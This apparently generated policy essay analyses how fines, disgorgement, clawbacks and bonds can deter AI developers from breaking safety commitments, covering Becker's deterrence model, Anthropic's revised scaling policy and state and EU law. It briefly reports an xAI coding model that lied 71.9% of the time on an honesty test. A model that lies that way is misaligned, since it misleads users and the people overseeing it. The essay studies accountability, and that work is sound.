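# Designing financial penalties that deter AI developers from trading safety commitments for revenue

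## What are safety commitments, and when does breaking one pay?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their safety commitments are public promises to test a model before release, guard it against theft, hold it back until safeguards are ready, and report what they find. Keeping such a promise can cost revenue. Breaking one has usually cost little, because most began as voluntary statements with no penalty attached. Lawmakers, courts and company boards can change this by making the company, or the people who run it, pay for broken promises.

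A safety commitment is a developer's stated promise, voluntary or required by law, to test, safeguard, delay or report on its models. The gain from breaking one is how much more the developer earns than it would have by keeping it. Breaking a commitment pays when that gain exceeds what the developer can expect to lose, including customers, staff and reputation as well as any penalty.

### Pledges, frameworks and missions

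The loosest promises are pledges to governments. In 2023 the White House began collecting a set of eight commitments from AI companies, including red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find flaws) and protection against theft. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed a further set, promising to write safety frameworks and follow them.

A safety framework is a company's own set of rules for dangerous capabilities. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by METR, a research group that advised companies on the idea, says a framework should specify what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its present protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling up. METR expected from the start that voluntary commitments would not contain the risks. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023,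 and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Laws in California and the European Union make part of this a legal duty, as does a New York law from January 2027.

Mission commitments concern what the organisation is for. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the application to sell shares to the public, Anthropic tells investors that it must balance their financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty doesn't specify how much weight each of the three gets. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors,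 though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the share structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. A charity's duty is stricter because it must use its assets for its charitable purpose. A duty of that kind is central to the lawsuits over OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit.

### What keeping a promise costs

Delay is the most direct cost of a safety commitment. A developer earns nothing from a model it holds back until safeguards are ready, and customers who want the best model can buy a rival's. Safeguards can also reduce sales after release, when a developer refuses certain users or blocks certain uses. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* told prospective shareholders to watch for slower product releases and for limits on what the company can earn from its most capable models. Axios' *Anthropic IPO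 storylines to watch* (2026) also raised the possibility that some investors would value the shares lower because of the company's mission.

Computing power is a less visible expense. The stricter safeguards Anthropic was planning in 2024 included software that screens users' requests and the model's answers in real time, and heavier checks run afterwards on suspicious traffic (Anthropic, 2026). Chips used for this work cannot serve paying customers at the same time, and chips are developers' scarcest resource. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within twelve months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

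The same filing shows how much money is at stake. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, thirteen times the figure for the same period of 2025. Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI* gives a rougher and older number for OpenAI of about $2 billion a month in spring 2026.

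A developer gains less than its full revenue by avoiding a delay, because it would have kept selling its other models and made some of the postponed sales later. But even a modest fraction of revenue is a large sum. If holding back a new model for a month cost Anthropic a tenth of that month's revenue, it would lose around $570 million.

A company can also gain from a breach while losing money. Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in the same quarter, and Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that it had slipped back into an operating loss. (The nine-month loss of $104 billion is mostly a $94 billion accounting charge related to financing agreements.) The company gains if it ends up better off than if it had kept the promise, even if that only means a smaller loss.

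A safety delay loses a developer more revenue when its rivals do not wait. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter growth at 45%, which was slow for the company, and links the slowdown to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's. Others attribute it to the season. If Mowshowitz is right, falling a few months behind slows revenue growth almost immediately, and developers will know this when they consider a safety delay.

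### How well companies kept their White House pledges

The most thorough evidence on promises without penalties comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They split the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge, and scored all 16 signatories on each. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Two researchers scored each of the 480 items independently and agreed on 75.6% of them; the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

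The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0% and Google with 76.7%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. It signed in July 2024, ten months after the last of the other companies. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

The differences between promises are more informative than the ranking. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since a report on capabilities is also an advertisement. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. The security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy, had the lowest average score. The paper gives this average as 17% in one place and 23% in another.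 The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which gets zero in the text and full marks in the detailed table. Watermarking scored 92.2%, but many companies earned those points by not making images or audio.

It is tempting to conclude that companies keep the promises that pay. I would be a fair guess, but the scores cannot establish it.

A zero means that the researchers found no public proof, which the companies had never promised to publish except under the commitment on public reporting. For weight security, they also have a good reason not to publish it, since a detailed account of the defences would help an attacker. Other scoring errors favour the companies. Wang and colleagues gave credit for minimal steps, even alongside contrary conduct. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through a partnership with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms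 prevents the detection of child exploitation. The 53% therefore measures disclosure up to 2024, and the remaining 47% is not a rate of broken promises. For nearly half the items, an outsider reading the companies' own publications could not confirm that the company had kept its word.

### Anthropic rewrites its policy

The best-documented case of a company changing a costly promise is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the original 2023 version, if a model reached a given level of dangerous capability, Anthropic would need a matching set of safeguards before going further, and it would stop if it could not build them in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models.

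Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version, of October 2024, widened this exception considerably, so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Few readers seem to have noticed. A critic replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong recalled that Anthropic employees, in almost every conversation about the policy, had described it as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

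On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the implied promise to pause. The company kept the safeguards it already had, but moved the more demanding ones, such as security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. In their place it promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes as "not hard commitments". The new text still provides for delay if Anthropic has a clear lead over everyone else, or if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have strong protections, but not in a tight race where even one close competitor lacks them.

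Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement: its tests could not determine whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the thresholds had failed to persuade anyone else to act; governments had moved slowly; and one company might be unable to build the higher safeguards alone. The underlying argument was that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

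The third reason is weaker than it looks. Anthropic may well have been unable to build the highest safeguards, but the old promise required it to pause in that case, and a company can always pause. Pausing had become too expensive. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. Karnofsky also argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that company policies could influence regulation without being ironclad.

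Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no developer's safety promises deserve any trust. Williams and Freund viewed the change negatively at first, then more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They still considered dropping the pause commitment a real loss, because breaking such a prominent promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, whereas a report admitting high risk will not. They also worried that other developers would copy the retreat without the added transparency.

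Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not commit it to doing so. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, the fourth revision since the rewrite. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

### Breach, withdrawal and loose interpretation

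Whether Anthropic "broke" its promise matters because a penalty requires a breach, meaning conduct contrary to a promise still in force. Anthropic admitted a trivial breach in 2024, when it finished a round of tests three days late. Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, describes a more serious possible breach. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK, and a week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the rule did not cover a model built for coding.

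That reply brings the dispute closer to loose interpretation, where the developer keeps the wording of a commitment but reads it in its own favour. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 is a clearer example. OpenAI rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk, and Gallagher reads the company's framework as requiring safeguards at that rating against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also act on their own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators found no ambiguity. No independent body existed to decide the question before release.

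A company withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did, by announcing that it no longer holds and acting differently from then on. A fine for breach cannot punish this, because the promise is no longer in force when the conduct occurs. To penalise withdrawal, the law would have to restrict the weakening of promises, or somebody would have to show that they had given the company something, such as a donation, in return for the original promise. A fine for breach can cover loose interpretation, but only if someone other than the developer decides what the promise means.

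The three also affect one another. Penalizing only breaches gives developers a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises. Gallagher sees this in Anthropic's decision to publish a separate, less detailed document to satisfy California's law while keeping its detailed policy voluntary.

### Four ways to make a company pay

Suppose a developer promises three months of testing, releases its model after one, and earns an extra $500 million by doing so. A fine is money the developer must pay the state, usually up to a limit set by statute, and its size need not depend on the $500 million. Lawyers call a fine a civil penalty when it requires no criminal conviction.

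Disgorgement is a court order to give up the profits of a wrong, so here the court would target the $500 million, regardless of how much, if anything, the victims had lost. A clawback recovers pay that an individual has already received, such as the bonus that the chief executive collected for the early launch. A bond is money or a guarantee that the developer posts before it trains or releases the model. The developer gets the bond back if it completes the three months of testing and forfeits it if it does not.

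## How large must a penalty be to deter?

A developer's expected loss from a breach depends on the size of the penalty and on the sanction probability, the chance that someone detects, proves and punishes the breach. If punishment is unlikely, a developer may find it worth risking a penalty several times larger than the gain.

### The break-even condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. The essay first appeared in 1968, and it dispenses with theories of the criminal character. People break a rule when they expect to get more out of doing so than out of anything else they could do with their time and money. Becker wrote the value of an offence as

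p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the probability of conviction, and U converts money into how much the offender values it. With probability p the offender ends up with Y − f, and otherwise with the whole of Y.

For a company, the simplest assumption is risk neutrality: it cares only about the average outcome, so a certain loss of $100 million is as bad as a one-in-ten chance of losing $1 billion. U then drops out. Write g for the gain from breaking a commitment and F for the penalty. The developer's expected profit from the breach is

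p × (g − F) + (1 − p) × g = g − p × F

The breach loses money on average once p × F exceeds g, so any penalty above the break-even level, g / p, deters. The factor 1 / p is the multiplier. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, traces it to the eighteenth-century reformer Cesare Beccaria and, more explicitly, to Jeremy Bentham.

Taking back the gain isn't enough to deter. If F equals g, the same equation gives an expected profit of (1 − p) × g, which is positive whenever some breaches go unpunished. *Due Process and Punitive Damages* (Hylton, 2007) gives the example of a habitual wrongdoer who takes $100 from each victim. If one victim in two sues and recovers $100, the wrongdoer keeps $100 of every $200 taken and carries on. To remove the profit, each successful suit has to cost the wrongdoer $200, or $2,000 if only one victim in twenty sues.

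Even if punishment were certain, a penalty would have to exceed the gain by at least a little to deter. Cooter (1999) points out in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis* that exact disgorgement, in which a wrongdoer surrenders only the gain, leaves the wrongdoer no worse off than before and so with no reason to hold back.

### A $400 million shortcut

Suppose a developer has promised to run a particular safety test before it releases its next model. It skips the test, releases the model two months early, and earns $400 million more than it would have by keeping the promise. That gain is modest by the industry's standards, at little more than two days of Anthropic's recent revenue. The probability that the developer will be sanctioned is 25%.

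If a developer gains $400 million by breaking a safety commitment and has a 25% chance of being sanctioned, the break-even penalty is $400 million divided by 0.25, or $1.6 billion. At that level, the developer has a 75% chance of keeping $400 million and a 25% chance of ending up $1.2 billion worse off, so its expected gain is zero. If a court could order only disgorgement, the developer would expect to come out $300 million ahead, because it would have only a 25% chance of losing the $400 million. A fine of twice the gain breaks even only when the chance of a sanction is 50%.

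Delay weakens the penalty further. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, assumes that professional criminals compare present values, meaning sums of money marked down according to how far off they are. Companies do this routinely. The developer has its $400 million now, while the penalty may come only after an investigation, a trial and appeals. If it pays five years later and discounts future money at 15% a year, each dollar of the penalty counts for about 50 cents when it makes its decision, because 1.15 to the fifth power is 2.01. With r for the discount rate and t for the delay in years, the break-even penalty becomes

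g × (1 + r)^t / p

which here is about $3.2 billion.

| Penalty | Developer's expected profit, payment at once | Developer's expected profit, payment after five years |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million (the exact gain) | $300 million | $350 million |
| $800 million | $200 million | $300 million |
| $1.6 billion | zero | $200 million |
| $3.2 billion | loss of $400 million | about zero |

Charging interest from the date of the breach would cancel the effect of delay if the interest rate matched the developer's own rate of 15%. At 5% interest, the fine before interest would still have to be about $2.5 billion.

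When a sanction is unlikely, small changes in its probability greatly change the break-even penalty. Ignoring delay, that penalty is $800 million at a 50% probability, $4 billion at 10% and $40 billion at 1%. Craswell adds that deterrence depends on the probability the company believes in. A regulator that believes it catches a quarter of breaches might set a fine of $1.6 billion. A developer that privately puts its chance of punishment at 10% would treat that fine as an expected cost of $160 million and skip the test.

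Repeated breaches can increase a developer's risk of punishment. Stigler notes that if each offence has a probability p of detection, the chance of at least one detection in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If each breach has an independent 25% chance of detection, a developer that skips the test on four successive releases has a 68% chance of being caught at least once. If investigators then check the earlier records and punish all four breaches, the chance of punishment for each rises from 25% to 68%, and the break-even penalty falls to about $585 million per breach. A duty to keep test records would make such an investigation easier.

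If exposure would also cost the developer $200 million in departing customers, the penalty itself can be $200 million smaller.

For a risk-neutral company, only the probability of being caught multiplied by the penalty matters, so a government that doubles the probability can halve the fine. Catching offenders costs money, while raising a fine costs almost nothing, so Becker concluded that the cheapest policy would be to catch very few offenders and impose enormous fines on them. In practice, judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems disproportionate, and a fine cannot take more than the offender owns.

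Risk neutrality is only an approximation. A fine below $1.6 billion can deter a risk-averse company, but deterring a risk-seeking one takes a larger fine. Certainty of punishment is commonly observed to deter better than severity, and Becker took this as a sign that offenders tend to be risk-seeking. Some developers may be too, since a company that expects to fail unless it releases its model first has little to lose from a large fine.

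### Should the penalty follow the gain or the harm?

Many economists would start from the harm an offence causes rather than from the developer's gain. In Becker's analysis, the best fine equals the harm that one more offence does to everyone else, plus the cost of catching the offender, so the fine works as a price. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) describes a firm that can either dump a pollutant or pay to haul it to a disposal site. If the fine equals the harm from dumping, the firm dumps only when hauling would cost more than the harm, and dumping is then better for society too. A fine that always exceeded the firm's savings would stop the dumping even in those cases.

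In an earlier working paper, *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, Polinsky and Shavell (1993) compare penalties based on the offender's gain with penalties based on the victim's harm, assuming that the legal system makes mistakes. If an act earns a person $1,000 and the court estimates the gain at $950, a penalty equal to that estimate leaves a $50 profit. Someone who foresees the error will therefore commit the act, whether the victim loses $2,000 or $200,000. A penalty based on harm can deter the act even when the court's estimate is badly wrong. If the true harm is $200,000, the court would have to underestimate it by more than 99% before the act became profitable.

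Polinsky and Shavell then simulated a million people whose possible gains and harms each ranged from $1 to $100. With perfect information, either kind of penalty gave the best possible result. When the court could be wrong by up to a dollar about both the gain and the harm, social welfare (total gains minus total harms) fell by 32% under gain-based penalties and by less than 1% under harm-based ones. Even when errors about the harm could reach $25, welfare fell by only 4% under harm-based penalties, compared with 35% under gain-based ones.

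That is a strong case against charging exactly the estimated gain, even with the multiplier. If the developer gains $400 million but the regulator estimates $380 million and multiplies that by four, the fine is $1.52 billion and the developer still expects to make $20 million. But a regulator can easily add a safety margin. If it fears its estimate is up to 30% too low, it can divide a $1.6 billion fine by 0.7 and charge about $2.3 billion. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge near the end of the paper that a penalty based on gain plus a margin might be better than one based on harm, because smaller penalties cost less to impose.

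They also object that taking away the wrongdoer's gain deters too little when harm is only a possibility. Suppose an act earns $100 and has a 50% chance of causing $500 of harm, and the law intervenes only if the harm occurs. Taking the gain then costs the wrongdoer $50 on average, which is less than the act earns, while charging for the harm costs $250 on average, which is more.

For AI, this objection mainly affects when the penalty should fall due. Suppose skipping the test adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident. If the developer forfeits its $400 million only after such an accident, its expected cost is $400,000. If it pays for skipping the test, whether or not an accident follows, the probability of a sanction is the chance of getting caught.

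The case for eliminating the gain rests on the view that some gains have no value to society. Stigler doubted that society places any value on what an offender gets out of murder or arson, and without such value there is no reason to allow the offence at any price. In *The Theory of Penalties and the Economics of Criminal Law*, Hylton (2005) tries to reconcile Becker's fines, which make offenders bear the social cost, with legal scholar Richard Posner's view that penalties should deter offences completely. Each is right for some kinds of conduct. In a later paper, Hylton argues that a business that causes ordinary accidents should pay for the harm, while one that injures people deliberately should lose everything it made from the transaction.

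Perry and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko argue in *Income-Dependent Punitive Damages* that the law should remove the wrongdoer's gain in two situations. The first is when society wants to stop the conduct altogether, because the gain is illegitimate or because the conduct does damage that the courts don't count. If such an act earns $5,000 and costs the victim $1,000, having to compensate the victim will not prevent it. The second is when the parties could easily have struck a bargain beforehand. In Cooter's example, someone who wants a neighbour's golf clubs should buy them, because a sale settles their value more cheaply than a lawsuit after a theft.

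Cooter argues that if the law allows an act at a price, the price should fully compensate the victim, but if the law forbids the act, the penalty should exceed the wrongdoer's gain.

### Which kind of wrong is a broken safety promise?

Unlike arson, skipping a safety test benefits customers, who get a better model two months sooner. Part of the $400 million gain reflects what that is worth to them. Another part is probably business taken from rivals, including rivals that delayed their own models to finish testing. That part moves money between companies and adds little for society. Because the gain has some social value, though less than $400 million, a harm-based penalty is worth considering.

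The expected harm is hard to quantify. Suppose an accident would cost $100 billion. If skipping the test raises the chance of an accident by one in a thousand, the expected harm is $100 million, which is less than the developer's $400 million gain. If that whole gain counts as a benefit to society, then by Becker's reasoning the developer should be allowed to skip the test and pay. If skipping the test raises the chance by one in a hundred, the expected harm is $1 billion, and the penalty with a multiplier of four is $4 billion. Anthropic's own tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and a court is unlikely to do better at distinguishing a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk. The cost of the accident is just as speculative.

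This weakens Polinsky and Shavell's case for basing penalties on harm. When offenders can foresee the court's errors, their proof that harm-based penalties are better holds only if errors about the harm stay below a certain limit, and their simulation allowed errors of up to a quarter of the largest harm. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ by a factor of ten or more. When offenders cannot foresee the errors, harm-based penalties are better without that limit if the errors average zero, but nobody has shown that errors in estimates of catastrophic AI risk do. The developer's gain is also hard to measure, but the developer's accounts and forecasts at least put bounds on it.

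Cooter offers a way to set damages when no sum could compensate for the harm, as with the death of a child. The court divides the cost of the precaution the community expects by the reduction in risk it brings. If people ought to spend $100 to cut the risk of a child's death by 0.0001, liability for the death should be $1 million, and a rational company will then take the precaution. For AI, the court could use the precaution the developer itself promised. If that precaution costs $400 million in lost earnings and prevents one accident in a thousand releases, liability for the accident would have to be $400 billion.

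No developer could pay a penalty that large. The calculation also repeats the multiplier, with the small chance of an accident in place of the chance of getting caught. A penalty for the breach itself avoids the problem, because investigators should be able to detect a skipped test far more often than one time in a thousand.

The argument from bargaining also favours penalties that remove the developer's gain. The public cannot negotiate with a developer directly, but a regulator can do so on its behalf. A developer that considers a promised test useless can explain why before the release and ask for an exemption, which costs much less than litigation five years later. A penalty well above the gain gives it a reason to ask. Some tests will stop being informative because the field moves fast, and without an exemption procedure, a gain-based penalty would enforce those too.

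For a specific safety commitment, the better starting point for a penalty is the developer's gain from breaking it divided by the probability of being sanctioned, with a margin for error. Harm remains the natural basis for compensation after an accident, when the losses can be measured.

### When the multiplier goes wrong

Craswell accepts that the multiplier works if a court calculates it separately for every offender, but argues that a multiplier is almost never necessary. Legislators usually prefer a single multiplier for everyone, such as the triple damages in American antitrust law, and this can deter far too much.

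Craswell's example is a firm with a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. The firm could reduce the damage to $5 million by altering its operations. This change saves society $10,000 on average (1% of $1 million), so the firm should make the change if it costs less than that. If the firm has a 25% chance of being held liable for any leak, the change saves the firm only $2,500, and multiplying damages by four corrects the incentive exactly.

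But careful firms often escape liability more easily, because prosecutors and courts give them the benefit of the doubt. Suppose the alteration also lowers the firm's chance of liability from 25% to 10%. Its expected liability then falls from $15,000 to $5,000, and that $10,000 reduction is the right incentive without any multiplier. If the law still multiplies everyone's damages by four, the incentive rises to $40,000, and the firm will spend up to four times what the alteration is worth. A multiplier tailored to each firm would fix this, but, oddly, the careful firm would then pay $50 million for its leak and the careless one $24 million.

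What matters in Craswell's analysis is the difference between what a firm expects to pay if it behaves well and if it behaves badly. The same is true of a promised test. Let q be the chance that a developer that kept its promise pays the penalty anyway, because a regulator or court makes a mistake. Keeping the promise then reduces the expected penalty by only (p − q) × F, so the break-even penalty is

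g / (p − q)

If the guilty have a 25% chance of being punished, a 5% chance of punishing the innocent raises the penalty needed from $1.6 billion to $2 billion, as Stigler's remark that convicting the innocent encourages crime suggests. These mistakes also make good behaviour costly, since a developer that ran its test still loses an average of $100 million per release.

Some useful models would never be released under those conditions. Hylton's 2007 paper shows how this happens. A business earns $1,000 on a transaction that may cause a $100 injury, and by spending $20 on precautions it can cut the chance of injury from 75% to 25%. A penalty of $100 per injury is enough to make it take the precautions, because they cost $20 and reduce its expected penalty by $50. A penalty of $4,000 per injury would cost the business an average of $1,000 per transaction even with precautions. That is all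 it earns, so it might as well close. Society would lose the transactions without gaining any extra precautions, because the business would already take them at $100.

A very high penalty is harmless if the rule is clear and the courts make no mistakes. Craswell notes that the penalty could in theory be infinite, since anyone can avoid it by complying. "Run this test before release" comes close to such a rule, because records will normally show whether the developer ran the test. A promise to have sufficient safeguards is much less clear, as OpenAI's dispute with its critics over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. If $2 billion depended on how a court read such a promise, a cautious developer might add safeguards of little use or hold back a model that was safe enough.

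Calculating the multiplier also requires the detection rate, which regulators rarely know. Perry and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko call the true rate extremely difficult to determine, and report experiments in which mock jurors ignored it when setting punitive damages. They also warn that if criminal and administrative penalties already make up for wrongs that escape private lawsuits, multiplying the damages in those lawsuits as well may deter too much.

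*Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?* (Hylton and Miceli, 2004) finds that the simple 1 / p formula does not suit private lawsuits, because the size of the award influences how many people sue. A multiplier based on last year's rate of lawsuits would be too high once larger awards attracted more suits. This problem matters less for a fine that only a public regulator can impose.

Craswell's objections apply most strongly to accidents, where harm varies by degrees and even careful firms sometimes pay. For a skipped test, $1.6 billion is a minimum, and a higher penalty does harm only to the extent that innocent developers risk paying it too. It makes sense to reserve multiplied penalties for promises whose breach is easy to recognise, and to put more effort into detection. If the sanction probability rose from 25% to 50% while the probability of a wrongful penalty stayed at 5%, the break-even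 penalty would fall from $2 billion to about $890 million. The expected cost to an innocent developer would fall from $100 million to about $44 million.

### Small breaches and large ones

Even if lawmakers consider every breach unacceptable, giving them all the maximum penalty would remove the incentive not to move from a small offence to a larger one. Economists call this incentive marginal deterrence. Stigler illustrated the problem with a thief who loses a hand for stealing $5, and so may as well steal $5,000.

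A flat penalty can make two breaches profitable together even when neither is profitable alone. Suppose the developer in the example has also promised a security upgrade and can save $200 million by leaving it out. The law imposes a single $1.6 billion penalty, however many safety commitments the developer breaks. Skipping the test alone earns $400 million and carries an expected penalty of $400 million, so it yields no profit. Leaving out the upgrade alone saves $200 million and carries the same expected penalty, so it loses $200 million on average. If the second breach doesn't make detection more likely, doing both brings in $600 million against an expected penalty of still only $400 million, for an expected profit of $200 million.

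The remedy is to penalise each breach separately. An additional $800 million for the missing upgrade would raise the expected cost to $600 million and remove the profit. Similarly, a fine for each further day an untested model remains released gives the developer a reason to withdraw it, which a single fine does not. Stigler expected enforcement agencies to supply some marginal deterrence of their own accord, because they pursue large offences harder and so catch more of them. In the example, committing both breaches would become unprofitable if it raised the sanction probability from 25% to above 37.5%.

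The expected penalty has to rise with the gain, but the fine need not. If a developer saves $20 million through a minor breach that has a one in a hundred chance of being detected, the multiplier gives a fine of $2 billion, more than the fine for skipping the test. The expected penalty for the minor breach is still only $20 million, so the developer still has an incentive not to do something worse. But a court would have trouble defending such a fine, and most legislators would not write it into law.

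Any upper limit on penalties makes this problem worse. If a court can take at most $1.6 billion, because of a statutory cap or the limits of the developer's assets, lawmakers have to reserve that sum for the worst breaches. The penalty for a late safety report must then be much smaller, even where a low detection rate would justify a multiplier of fifty.

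## What do current laws charge for a breach, and how high can a penalty go?

California's law on frontier AI, the first of its kind in the United States, limits fines to $1 million per violation. A fine would have to be $1.6 billion to remove the profit from the skipped test in the example. The European Union can get much closer to that amount because its limit rises with a company's turnover. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion under a consumer law that limits fines to $5,000 per violation. The total could be that high because a jury had found almost 44 million violations.

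### A million dollars per violation

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its fines apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer violates the act if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report a serious safety incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the fine depends on the violation's severity.

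SB 53 therefore turns a company's published promise into a legal duty. If the developer's framework includes the safety test, skipping the test is a violation even if no accident follows, and a court rather than the developer decides what the wording means. But the developer writes the framework and can openly withdraw a promise from it without a fine, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The law also doesn't cover promises that a company leaves out of its framework. This matters because Anthropic wrote a separate, less detailed document for California.

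New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's text, including the requirement that developers comply with their own frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had approved $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the lower figures before signing the act in December 2025. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

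With a 25% chance of a sanction, a $1 million fine costs the developer $250,000 on average, against a gain of $400 million. Better detection would barely help, because a developer that was certain to pay would still keep $399 million. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. If three states each collected $3 million for the same skipped test, the total would still be only $9 million. Even the $30 million that New York's legislature first wanted for repeat violations is less than 2% of the $1.6 billion break-even penalty.

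Fines of this size can still deter breaches that save a developer little money, such as filing a report late to save $100,000. When a breach would save much more, the deterrent has to come from elsewhere, such as customers leaving after a court finds that the developer broke its word. In the example, losing those customers would have to reduce the developer's profit by about $1.6 billion.

### Three per cent of turnover

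The EU AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that these powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently infringed the act's duties, refused to supply information or supplied false information, denied access to a model the Commission wanted to evaluate, or ignored an order to fix a problem.

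The EU AI Act does not list a company's breach of its own safety framework among the grounds for a fine. The act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's 2025 code of practice fills in the details, and signatories promise to write a safety framework and carry it out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused. To fine a signatory for skipping a test that its framework requires, the Commission must show that the company breached one of the act's own duties. The broken promise would be useful evidence, and the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets the fine.

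A fine limit of 3% of turnover reaches $1.6 billion when turnover is about $53 billion. Anthropic is close to that amount. If its fourth-quarter revenue only matches its third, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion and its maximum fine will be $1.5 billion. Meta's turnover exceeds $200 billion, so its maximum fine is above $6 billion.

The act ties its limit on fines to turnover in the preceding financial year. In EU competition law, similar wording means the year before the Commission's decision. If that reading holds here, the limit for a fast-growing company depends heavily on when the decision comes. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2025 was about $2.6 billion. Even if its revenue for the whole year reached $5 billion, a decision in 2026 could cost the company no more than $150 million, well below the gain from the skipped test. A decision in 2027 could cost it ten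 times as much. Delay normally weakens a penalty because developers discount future losses, but a limit tied to turnover can grow faster than a developer's discount rate.

A cap set as a percentage of turnover rises as the company grows, but it can still be too low to deter a breach. Three per cent of a year's turnover is about eleven days of revenue. If the chance of a sanction is 25%, the maximum fine deters only breaches that gain less than 0.75% of turnover, or under three days of revenue. A month's lead over a rival could easily be worth more. The Commission is also unlikely to impose the maximum every time, since the fine must be proportionate to the gravity and duration of the infringement, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce it.

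The power to restrict a model's sale may deter more than the fine. Suppose a developer has revenue of $185 million a day, a fifth of it from the EU. Taking all its models off the EU market would cost it $37 million in revenue a day, and the total would pass $1.6 billion in about six weeks. Removing only the offending model would cost less. Unlike a fine, this loss stops when the developer finishes the test, so it has a reason to finish quickly.

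Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that the Commission began enforcement by sending information requests to more than 30 companies on 1 September.

### A voluntary accord and several proposals

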